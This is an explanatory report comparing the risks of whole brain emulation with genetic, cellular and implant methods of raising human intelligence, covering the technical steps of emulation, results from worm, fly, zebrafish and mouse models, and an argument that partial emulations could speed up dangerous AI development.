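# The risks of whole brain emulation compared with other ways of raising human intelligence

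## The methods compared and what counts as risk

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a human brain in enough detail to rebuild it as a computer program that thinks and behaves as that person did. Nobody has done it. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists the attractions: the program (an emulation) might run faster than a biological brain, copy itself, and keep backups while it experiments with changes to its own workings. Some people who want to raise human intelligence therefore count emulation as one way to do it. The other methods start from a living brain or an embryo and use genes, signalling molecules, extra tissue or electrodes. Some supporters of raising human intelligence regard emulation as the most dangerous method, but think an emulation would be safer than an artificial intelligence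 designed from scratch. These two opinions are consistent because they compare emulation with different things.

The wish for higher intelligence comes, in this literature, mostly from worry about AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, argued that people alive today cannot work out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do) in a way that ends well for humanity. His remedy is to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population, 15 points on an IQ test, and by his figures about one person in a trillion stands seven of them above the mean. In a later blog post, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he gives a shorter argument, the "reversal test". Making people less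 intelligent would presumably not lower the risk of human extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. (He adds that this is not actually a proof.)

A commenter on his essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* (2026) objected to this motive because they expect that people with enhanced minds would do better research both on making AI safe and on making it powerful, which would leave the world about where it was. If the commenter is right, the case for every method is weaker, but the methods' ranking by danger doesn't change.

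### The methods

**Whole brain emulation.** Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described the goal as scanning a brain automatically, decoding its circuits, and generating a simulation that corresponds one-to-one to the functions of the real brain, with a real or virtual body attached. The program has to keep behaving as that person over long periods, not just for thirty seconds. A chatbot built from someone's writings and personality tests does not qualify, although LessWrong's page lists that as one possible route. A faithful emulation would be no cleverer than the person scanned, so the gain would have to come from running it faster, running many copies, or improving the software afterwards. As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. Even a complete wiring map of a mouse brain is still a plan, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*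 estimates would cost about $100 million and take five years. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

**Germline engineering** means choosing or editing the genome of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child carries more of the genetic variants associated with a trait. Intelligence depends on many variants of small effect, which a polygenic score combines into one prediction. In the simple form, embryo selection, a company scores a couple's IVF embryos and the parents pick one. Stronger forms would involve editing stem cells, or repeatedly selecting among cells or chromosomes in the laboratory, and then growing a child from the result. Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck for these stronger forms is the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes it uses. An engineered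 cell with the wrong marks will not develop into a healthy baby, and nobody yet knows how to set them reliably.

Companies already sell embryo selection. Benson-Tilsen, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as TsviBT, names Genomic Prediction as the first company to offer polygenic embryo screening and Herasight as the one that offers predictions of an embryo's expected IQ. How well those predictions work is disputed. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that some early scores mixed direct genetic effects with the advantages of well-off families, so companies have to test their scores on pairs of siblings. The newsletter article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that scores for cognitive and behavioural traits often lose a substantial part of their predictive power in that test.

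**Adult gene editing** would put the same variants into the brain cells of a grown person. The edits would be harder to deliver than in an embryo, which begins as one cell, because an adult brain has billions of cells and many would never receive them. The editing tools also damage DNA, and some of the relevant genes are no longer active after childhood. Nobody has reported raising an adult's intelligence in this way.

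**Signalling molecules** are a more speculative idea. Genes switch one another on and off in networks, and a few signals, such as hormones, sometimes control a large network. If researchers could find the signals that give a child's brain its capacity for learning, doctors might give them to adults. No such treatment exists for people, and Benson-Tilsen writes that he has not looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

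**Tissue transplants** would have surgeons place laboratory-grown neurons in the brain. One proposed version would add more than a hundred million. Researchers have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, and human brain tissue grown in culture has integrated to some degree into the brains of mice. No one has shown that added tissue makes a healthy person more intelligent. The arrangement of the new neurons may matter as much as their number, and the connections between distant brain regions may limit thought more than neuron count does.

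**Brain interfaces** use electrodes to pass signals between a brain and a computer, between two brains, or between areas of one brain that have few natural connections. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a link to a computer would help much with hard thinking, because nobody knows how to write code that transforms neural signals usefully. He has more hope for the other two kinds of link, because neurons already organise themselves around other neurons. Surgeons already implant electrodes in people, but in 2024 he counted fewer than ten thousand connections in current devices, and he thinks a large effect within one brain would need a million or more. The electrodes of that time also killed more neurons than they recorded from.

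His overview covers search engines, mathematical proof and research institutions as well. Those change no brain, and they fall outside the comparison.

### Benson-Tilsen's ranking and its reasons

This report examines a judgement that Benson-Tilsen makes in a few lines of the 2024 overview. He calls emulation a "0-to-1 move", whereas the other methods modify a normal human brain, and he concludes that starting from zero is "more difficult, more speculative, and riskier". If engineers make a mistake through ignorance when editing an embryo, it still develops in a womb and the child grows up in a family, and those processes supply nearly everything the engineers do not understand. If the edits do nothing, the result is an ordinary child. An emulation has no such default, so anything its builders fail to put in is either missing or replaced by something else.

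He gives four reasons:

- Neuroscientists have some grip on what a neuron does within a second (its forward dynamics) and know little about the processes that take longer than about five seconds. The slow processes include the update rules, by which neurons and their connections change with experience, and without them there is no learning and no thinking worth the name.
- An experiment that tests whether the whole emulation works would be extremely expensive. Tests of single components are cheaper but hard to calibrate, because it is unclear what to compare the component with.
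- Partial success might amount to a major advance towards AGI. A program has no skull to limit its size, so whatever works can grow with the hardware.
- Value drift, an unintended change in what a mind cares about, is more likely than with other methods. The structures beneath the cortex carry much of what people value, they are more varied than the cortex, and so they take more scientific work to model. Builders who copy what they can and fill in the rest by seeing what runs may end up with a mind that works and wants the wrong things.

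Two of these reasons, ignorance of slow processes and the cost of experiments, make a project likely to fail, which need not hurt anyone. They become dangerous when combined with the other two. People who do not understand the update rules will be tempted to substitute something that performs well, and people who cannot test the whole system will find it hard to notice that the substitute has changed the person. The phrase "0-to-1" describes the engineering, but an emulation copies a brain that already works. How far the phrase also describes the resulting mind depends on how much of the program comes from the scan and how much from the builders' guesses.

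The methods also differ in whom they could harm. The same overview lists many problems with the biological and implant methods: an embryo cannot consent, large transplants require dangerous surgery, and the side effects of signalling molecules are unknown. He also cites what he calls Algernon's law: if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and did not, the change probably had no effect on reproductive success or reduced it. Modern conditions remove some of those drawbacks (someone with enough food can easily support a brain that uses more energy), but perhaps not all. Most of these harms fall on the person treated, whereas he describes partial success in emulation as a danger to everyone. Someone who cared only about the safety of the first hundred patients could reasonably rank the methods differently.

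The ranking is the opinion of one informed writer who favours germline engineering. He regards it as the method that will work and organises a conference on it. The overview opens with a table that scores the methods, but he repeatedly labels its contents "made-up numbers", so nobody should cite the table as a measurement. In an older LessWrong discussion of emulation, a participant also expected the other methods to carry much lower risks, but added that their effects would typically be smaller too, which matters because a method can look safe simply by doing little.

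### The finished emulation, the research, and the baseline

People who call emulation dangerous may mean that a finished emulation would itself be a danger. Benson-Tilsen writes in a 2026 essay that it would be "both very powerful" and "disconnected from humanity". It could damage its own values while trying to improve itself, or power could corrupt it as power corrupts people. He takes these dangers seriously but thinks they are probably well worth accepting, given how likely he thinks AGI is to wipe out humanity otherwise. An emulation that really was a human being would, in a sense, be an AGI that already shared human values.

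In that essay he objects to the research because scientists working towards a whole emulation would first produce partial brain emulations. These are programs, or the knowledge to write them, that reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a person. AI developers could build on them. He judges that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad and that solving nearly all of it would be great, but that a project which makes progress will most likely stop within the bad range.

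His argument can be written as an inequality, though he does not use these symbols. Let *p* be the chance that a project finishes and *q* the chance that it gets far enough to release dangerous partial results. He holds that every project that finishes has passed through that stage, so *q* is at least as large as *p*. If a finished emulation would do an amount of good *B*, and the partial results an amount of harm *H*, the project is worth starting only when *pB* > *qH*, or *B*/*H* > *q*/*p*. If one in twenty of the projects that reach the dangerous stage finished, the finished emulation would have to do more than twenty times as much good as the partial results do harm. Someone can therefore accept that *B* is very large, as he does, and still oppose the research.

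*H* also depends on the kind of research. The commenter who doubted the benefits of enhanced minds shares his default suspicion of emulation projects, but makes an exception for mapping the connectome, the brain's neurons and the connections between them. The commenter expects such maps to teach us more about making AI safe than about making it powerful.

How risky emulation looks also depends on what it is compared with. Benson-Tilsen's 2024 ranking compares it with people whose brains have been enhanced by other means. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mostly compares it with other forms of AI. Emulation has advantages in that comparison, because people have long experience of understanding human minds and a copied brain seems more likely than a designed system to have human motives. The profile also warns that those motives might not survive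 in such an alien setting, and that humans can be cruel. An emulation can also be compared with an ordinary person. Even a perfect emulation of a kind and sensible person looks worrying beside the original, because it could run at many times normal speed and make a thousand copies of itself.

So a writer can consistently hold that an edited human is less dangerous than an emulation, and an emulation less dangerous than an AI designed from scratch. Benson-Tilsen's two texts give roughly this ordering. "Emulation is risky" and "emulation is comparatively safe" both describe it fairly, but each leaves out one end. The baseline also affects the inequality. *B* is enormous if the alternative is extinction by AGI and nothing else can prevent it. If edited humans could do the same job in time, *B* would be much smaller, while the harm from partial results would stay the same.

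Emulation and AI may also both arrive, though comparing their risks assumes that only one will. 80,000 Hours points out that people might build emulations first and then more capable AI. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, and the total risk could be higher than if AI had come first, even if the emulations were safer than the AI.

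## How a brain emulation would be made and where errors enter

A scan shows only the structure of dead tissue. The builders of an emulation have to use other evidence, mostly recordings from other cells and other animals, to work out how that tissue behaved when it was alive.

The fullest survey of the methods is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which covers the worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Two of its five authors have a stake in particular results. Philip Shiu is first author of the best-known fly simulation, and Anton Arkhipov works at the Allen Institute, which built one of the mouse models. The survey distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is not an emulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood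 event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or recognise that it has no memory of it.

### From a living brain to a wiring diagram

The work begins with fixation, in which technicians pump chemicals through the brain to hold its structure in place. Fixation preserves the shapes of the cells and the positions of many proteins, but it kills the brain and stops all activity, so nobody can later stimulate a neuron to see how it responds. Researchers must record the person's neurons before fixation, and these recordings will be sparse. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the best probes that surgeons have tried in patients follow about 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once from a single insertion, for 10 to 20 minutes.

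For electron microscopy, a machine then cuts the tissue into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, or shaves the block layer by layer and photographs each new surface. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be as thin as about 50 nanometres, so one torn or missing section can interrupt the tracing of many axons.

Expansion microscopy avoids most of the fine cutting. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart, usually expanding the tissue to between 4 and 16 times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were too small before. Uneven swelling distorts the map, and large pieces of tissue are hard to expand evenly.

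An electron microscope shows shape in fine detail, including individual synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), but it shows little of the chemistry. Researchers cannot tell from the images which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) a cell has, and these affect how strong the synapse is and how readily the cell fires. Researchers also often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links about 2 nanometres across.

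In expanded tissue, researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins to identify some receptor types. One team used a method called LICONN to map about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. They could tell excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to. Another team labelled more than 20 proteins in a single sample. But researchers have to choose the proteins in advance, so they miss any they didn't think to stain for.

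Next, software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The software can split one neuron into fragments, which leaves the emulated cell without some of its inputs, or merge two neurons, which makes them act as one. Even very small error rates matter because the fibres are so long. A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software made an average of one error per million images, it would follow that axon correctly about 95% of the time, but a ten-centimetre axon less than 1% of the time.

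Correcting these errors by hand is slow. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the first release contained 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. But automation is improving quickly. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, writes in Asimov Press that Google's PATHFINDER tool reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match the two ends of a fibre even when a section between them is missing.

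If tracing errors are random, they may do less harm than expected from their number, because they resemble the scattered loss of cells and connections that brains often tolerate. A wrong assumption about a type of receptor is more serious because it biases every synapse with that receptor in the same direction.

### From a wiring diagram to a running program

The builders now give each neuron a mathematical model. A simple one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks only the voltage *V* across the cell's membrane:

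*τ* d*V*/d*t* = (*V*₀ − *V*) + *R* Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *s*ⱼ(*t*) is the signal from neuron *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the strength of that connection, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. *R* is the membrane's resistance. Without input, the voltage returns to its resting value *V*₀ at a speed that depends on *τ*. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track each kind of ion channel separately, which requires many more numbers.

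The scan shows which neurons connect to which, and the number and size of the synapses give a rough idea of *w*. The scan doesn't show *τ* or the threshold, and with electron microscopy even the sign of *w* is partly a guess. Modellers fit the unknown numbers by adjusting them until the model's activity looks like recordings from real brains.

A good fit doesn't prove that the numbers are right, because different combinations can produce the same activity. To test them, researchers can engineer an animal's neurons to respond to light, switch one on, and watch what the others do. They can't yet do this in living people, for ethical reasons and because delivering the genes and light is difficult. Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain either, because the tissue scatters light and individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres look blurred. Modellers of any large brain will therefore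 have to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls an unsolved problem.

They will also have to pool data from many brains, so Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic rather than copies of a particular person with their memories. Such a program would be a great scientific achievement, but not the kind of whole brain emulation that matters for raising a person's intelligence.

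The last step is to run everything together with a body that supplies sensations and hormones. The closest thing to a human-scale attempt is a simulation of 86 billion neurons by researchers at Fudan University in 2024. As Schons recounts in Asimov Press, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show any cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The experiment showed that computers can hold a network of that size, but it is almost no evidence about whether anyone can copy a person.

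### Why slow changes are harder than fast ones

The voltage equation covers only the fast responses, the forward dynamics. Physiologists understand these responses fairly well because they can measure them directly. In a patch-clamp experiment, they seal an electrode tightly to the membrane of one cell, inject current, and record the voltage fast enough to see every spike. They can repeat the measurement many times, and can make it in living slices of human brain removed during surgery. If a model neuron responds differently from a real one, they find out within minutes.

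Once update rules come in, *w* is no longer a constant:

Δ*w* = *F*(recent activity, the cell's chemical state, signals from elsewhere)

Neuroscientists have candidates for parts of *F*. Under one well-known rule, a connection strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when it fires just after. Rules like this summarise laboratory experiments under controlled stimulation. Nobody knows whether they would keep a whole brain working properly through weeks of ordinary life.

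Many of the inputs to *F* are unobserved. Neuropeptides and other modulators chemically alter how large groups of neurons behave, sometimes for hours. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts validated sensors for about 12 to 15 of them, while studies of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides (about half of them classical neuropeptides). Learning also involves machinery inside the cell. When larval zebrafish learn over the long term to ignore a harmless stimulus, their neurons have to make new proteins, and a map of connections doesn't show the machinery that makes them.

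Update rules are hard to work out mainly because imaging at synaptic resolution destroys the tissue, so researchers can't see the same synapse in full detail before and after a few days of experience. Methods that work on living animals allow repeated imaging but miss much of the detail. Comparing different animals at different ages helps a little, and biologists have mapped worms at five stages of development. But even in worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, so it is hard to tell which differences are due to age.

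Modellers often avoid the problem by keeping the connections fixed. Such a model can respond to a stimulus, carry out a reflex, or keep a pattern of activity going for a while. It can also use knowledge already stored in the connections, so a good copy of a person might answer a question about her childhood. But it could not remember the conversation once the activity had died away. It also could not learn new motor skills, which even people with severe amnesia can do.

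Definitions differ on whether a brain emulation must be able to learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the survey's web summary, lists nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types and realistic timing as requirements for a minimal brain emulation, but not learning. Schons includes learning in his own requirements in Asimov Press. A program that a laboratory announces as a minimal brain emulation may therefore be unable to learn.

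Errors can grow once learning is switched on. In a frozen model, an error in *w* stays the same size, but when the update rules are running, an error in *F* changes *w* again each time the rule applies. If a rule made a connection a further 1% too strong every day and nothing corrected it, the connection would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep connection strengths within bounds, but the builders would have to reproduce those accurately too. Otherwise the program could match the person on its first day and later drift away from them in both character and memory.

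### What the animal work has achieved

Small animals show how far each part of the process has got. The figures below come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half the nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
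| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Large parts of the brain, with deep cells hard to separate |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly corrected | About 1 million neurons in the cortex |

No one has yet faithfully emulated the worm C. elegans, although biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand. One reason is that the diagram leaves out much of the signalling between neurons. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses. According to the survey, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, which are one class of these chemicals.

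OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm with basic locomotion. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, places them in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and feeds sensory input from the body back to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. But its builders checked only five neuron models against patch-clamp recordings, and they tuned the synaptic properties until the network's activity looked realistic.

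Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next, without modelling the underlying mechanism. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Their results implied that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm. Schons replies in Asimov Press that the worm is unusually hard to record because it bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons. This is a reasonable defence of the field, since nobody has yet had the data for a proper attempt, but it doesn't support the idea that a wiring diagram is most of what an emulation needs.

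The most successful brain model so far is of the fruit fly. A consortium mapped the adult fly's brain, which took 33 person-years of proofreading, and Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a network of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the strength of each connection from the map and used a computer's predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They fitted only one number, a scaling factor for all synapses, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding muscle's motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reports that 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were correct. The team checked them by recording, silencing and activating neurons in real flies.

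This is more than anyone could have expected if every molecular detail mattered. But the test was narrow, covering two circuits that neuroscientists already knew well. The model omits gap junctions and most modulation, and it does not learn. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those of a living fly.

Lappalainen and colleagues found the missing numbers another way. They used the wiring of the fly's visual system to build a model of about 45,000 of its neurons, then trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons came to respond much as real ones do. When the team altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the network performed much worse. The realistic responses count against Benson-Tilsen's worry about the practice of "fill in the gaps with whatever works". But the team could train the network on the right task because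 biologists already knew what the visual system was for. It's hard to say what the equivalent task would be for a whole person.

Training gave less encouraging results for Cowley and colleagues, who fitted a network to the courtship behaviour of 459 pairs of flies, including males in which they had silenced particular visual neurons. The network's internal activity had a correlation of only 35% with recordings from the real neurons.

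The larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test. Researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Once they finish mapping the wiring, they can measure how well the structure of a vertebrate's brain predicts its activity in the same individual.

Work on **the mouse** is much further behind. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then imaged a cubic millimetre of that tissue, which contained 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected just over 1,700 of the axons. A model can match the measurement its builders fitted even when its internal workings are wrong. The Allen Institute's model of a column of visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons, most of them simplified, and its firing rates resembled those of real mice.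 But a later study found that it got the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex wrong, and the modellers had to change connection strengths and add feedback connections to correct it.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute was still describing basic models of nearly all the neurons in the worm and the fly, and models of particular regions of the mouse brain.

### What a living brain supplies without a model

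Gene editing and implants don't require anyone to know *F*. If a doctor edits some genes in an adult's neurons, the cells go on making proteins, releasing peptides and adjusting their synapses as before, except where the edit changes something. Cells also go on working this way after an electrode is implanted, except where the electrode changes something. The company Neuralink reported that some of its implant's threads pulled out of one patient's brain after surgery. Engineers adjusted the implant's software to restore its performance, but the patient's brain didn't depend on that software to keep working.

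The protection that Benson-Tilsen describes for an edited embryo therefore also applies to adults. This is the strongest reason to think that biological and implant methods are less likely than emulation to produce a badly broken mind.

Other ways of raising human intelligence can still do harm. In a living brain, the effects of an edit also pass through processes that nobody has modelled, and some of the results will be unwelcome. A person's inherited biology may limit the damage from a mistake in one gene, or may spread it through every tissue where the gene is active.

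Tissue transplants fall partway between. New neurons would arrive with working update rules, but without the arrangement that development gave the rest of the brain. The builders of an emulation could copy that arrangement from the scan, but they would have to write the update rules themselves.

### Whether the missing detail matters

Much of this chemistry may be irrelevant to thought. A program can reproduce what a pocket calculator does without modelling its transistors, and perhaps a brain is similar. Memories last for decades even though cells constantly replace their proteins, so a memory can't depend on the exact position of every molecule.

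The animal results support this reply. Shiu's fly model performed well with one fitted parameter. Worms with quite different synaptic connections all crawl and feed. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a very simple model of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish's wiring, and it correctly predicted how strongly neurons in 20 other fish responded to eye position. These results would be very surprising if small differences in wiring or chemistry ruined these functions.

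But they all concern behaviour that most members of a species share and that lasts only seconds. Natural selection would tend to make the circuits behind such behaviour tolerant of variation, since an animal that could feed only with perfect wiring would soon die. A copy of a person must also preserve what distinguishes that person from others. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, which tests of feeding and grooming don't measure.

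The reply also does not distinguish what a program must represent from what its builders must measure. One number, *w*, may be enough to represent the mixture of receptors at a synapse. If so, the program can leave the receptors out, but its builders still have to find the right value of *w*, and the receptors may be the best evidence for it.

The case is weaker still for learning. Benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, act on one family of receptors and can stop people forming new memories while they are still able to hold a conversation. The zebrafish that needed new proteins to learn are further evidence of this. An emulation might be able to use a compact rule that captures the chemistry's effects without simulating every molecule, but the rule would have to get those effects right, and nobody has one that has been shown to do so in a whole brain.

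So the reply is plausible for forward dynamics but mostly untested for update rules. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes experiments to find out which details matter. Researchers would collect as much data as possible on the wiring, activity and molecules of the same small animals, build models with different amounts of detail, and see which omissions make the predictions worse. To test how well the models capture learning, the experiments would have to run for days rather than seconds. Despite its record, the worm is convenient for this because it learns to associate smells with food or harm and lives for about two weeks, so researchers could in principle test a model over a worm's entire lifetime.

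## Partial brain models and their use in AI

If researchers found out which details of a worm's neurons matter for learning, they would know how to build a small learning machine. Both brain emulation researchers and AI developers could use that knowledge. Benson-Tilsen's main objection to emulation research, in his 2026 essay, is that AI developers would benefit sooner and more than emulation researchers.

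### How partial success would reach AI developers

He uses "partial brain emulation" broadly. The program does not have to speak, think or learn, and even a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron could count.

Benson-Tilsen's argument starts from the claim that progress will be piecemeal. He expects years of expensive, noisy and incomplete results that slowly become cheaper and better, as scanners improve in resolution and depth and models of cells stay accurate for longer. He considers it very unlikely that a project would spend 95% of its time building a scanner, collecting no data, and then read out a whole brain at once.

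Some parts of the brain are far easier to model than others. Common cells are easier than rare ones, regions near the surface are easier than deep ones, and processes that take milliseconds are easier than those that take days. More money would speed up the work, but a project would still have the easy parts long before the hard ones. The cortex is fairly uniform, so a good model of one small patch might serve for much of it, which is not true of the more varied structures beneath it. Unfortunately, the cortex is also the part AI developers would most like to have, because it does much of the learning.

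He infers from this that powerful partial emulations will come before a whole one. If the finished program would be a mind able to change the course of history, a much less complete version will already be useful. Anyone who can copy a whole human brain could have copied a small piece of cortex some time earlier.

AI developers can use whatever the emulation project produces. They have the hardware, the staff and experience turning ideas about intelligence into working systems, and they don't need the result to resemble a person. In the discussion under the essay, a reader objected that a careful project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was not worried about the mouse itself, but about someone else taking its cortex, multiplying it many times over, and training it like any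 other network while the project moved on to larger animals.

If all four steps hold, the research does harm unless it succeeds almost completely. These steps are why he thinks that *q* in the earlier inequality, the chance of releasing dangerous partial results, is high for any project that makes real progress.

The weakest step in his argument is that AI researchers would adopt partial emulations, because he has no clear example of this. He reasons instead from AI safety research, where he thinks people who worked openly on ideas close to AGI sped it up without finding out how to make it safe. He concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience has had little to offer. This explanation is coherent, but it means that nobody can test the argument until there are partial emulations worth adopting.

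The existing by-products are modest. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes TensorStore, software that its connectomics team wrote to manage enormous image datasets and that machine learning engineers now use widely. TensorStore is a storage tool and contains nothing about how brains think. Still, it shows how easily tools move between the two fields, and some supporters of emulation want ideas to move between them too. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, says one benefit of brain emulation is that scientists could study the computational solutions nature has found and use them elsewhere.

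The reader who raised the mouse also argued that a leak would hardly matter, since AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from brains. Benson-Tilsen answered that this undercuts the case for building an emulation. An emulation could rescue people only if it could do something decisive that the companies' systems cannot. In that case, the ability would already be running on a computer before the project finished, and others could take it.

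This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their ability, but a weaker one to people who want them for their trustworthiness. An emulation no cleverer than the AI systems of its day might still be valuable because people had better reasons to trust it, and its makers could have built it without discovering any new ability.

### Secrecy, blind copying and electrical models

An emulation project could try to avoid the problem by keeping its results secret until the end. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for such a large project. A true human emulation would be by far the most complex structure people had ever made and would take many years to build. Staff would leave and take their methods with them. Even just learning that a method works would help outsiders, because they would know it was worth trying. Isolation also has a drawback, which he points out in the case of AI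 safety research. A closed group loses outside help, and the problem may be too hard for the group to solve alone.

Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it. With a scanner that recorded every atom, a team could run the result without learning how it worked, and destroy everything if it failed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it would fail in practice, though he admits he has not argued much for that view. His best evidence is that people who think emulation is easier than it looks usually have a shortcut in mind, such as reusing one neuron model across the brain, and each shortcut requires understanding something about how the brain works.

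Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks it is hopeless to copy a brain without understanding it. He notes that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate each transistor in the original machine. He concludes that nobody need fear emulation without understanding. Benson-Tilsen argues that if blind copying did work, a team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, and an AI developer could train that piece without understanding it. Developers already train networks whose inner workings they cannot explain.

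The third proposal is to model only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the update rules. The hope is that the algorithms AI developers would want are in the slow molecular processes, and that a large brain does its important computing without those processes. Benson-Tilsen argues that such a program might match the person for one or thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes. Because it could not learn, he guesses that it would be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have, so the proposal would avoid the danger but lose most of the benefit.

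One reader saw more promise in these short-lived copies. Many of them could each work on a small piece of a problem and pass the result along, and together they could do what no single copy could. Benson-Tilsen asked whether anyone would give even a 20% chance that copies lasting thirty seconds each, organised this way, could save the world within five years. He said the answer might decide for him whether connectome-based emulation research does net harm.

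He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience, formed most of these opinions recently, and has not tried hard to find a plan that would meet his objections.

### The older worry about neuromorphic AI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was among those who suggested before the essay that the science needed for emulation might produce powerful AI well before any emulation. The best-known version of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He described emulation and neuromorphic AI, which borrows algorithms or structure from the brain without copying any person, as coupled technologies, meaning that work on one tends to bring about the other. People who push for emulation might therefore get neuromorphic AI instead, even if an emulation would be safer than a designed AI.

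Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI could be the worst of the available outcomes. Such an AI might learn as the brain does but lack human motives. It would also be messier than a system designed from first principles, so its makers would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted.

Daniel Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes* (2017) compares AI built from the ground up, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation. Eth agreed that emulation would be the best of the three to develop first, and argued that the choice of research could affect which one arrives. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, at a scale that only very small probes could measure. An emulation would need those measurements, while neuromorphic AI could probably do without them, so he favoured work on the probes.

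Benson-Tilsen's version needs fewer assumptions. Bostrom's warning depends on neuromorphic AI being more dangerous than the AI that would otherwise have come first. Benson-Tilsen thinks that almost any AGI built soon would be a catastrophe, so his argument requires only that brain research bring the date forward. The difference matters more now than it did in 2014, because AI has since advanced a long way with little help from neuroscience. A brain algorithm discovered today would probably be added to an existing kind of system rather than become the basis of a rival one.

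### Flourish

At least one company, Flourish, is looking for such algorithms directly. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to a Wired report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

Thomas Reardon, a co-founder of the company, led the development of Internet Explorer at Microsoft, later trained as a neuroscientist, and ran the brain interface division at Meta. He wants to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), which also draws on Wired. The company told investors it would solve two problems with current AI, its energy consumption and its inability to keep learning. It concedes that it has no results to show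 yet.

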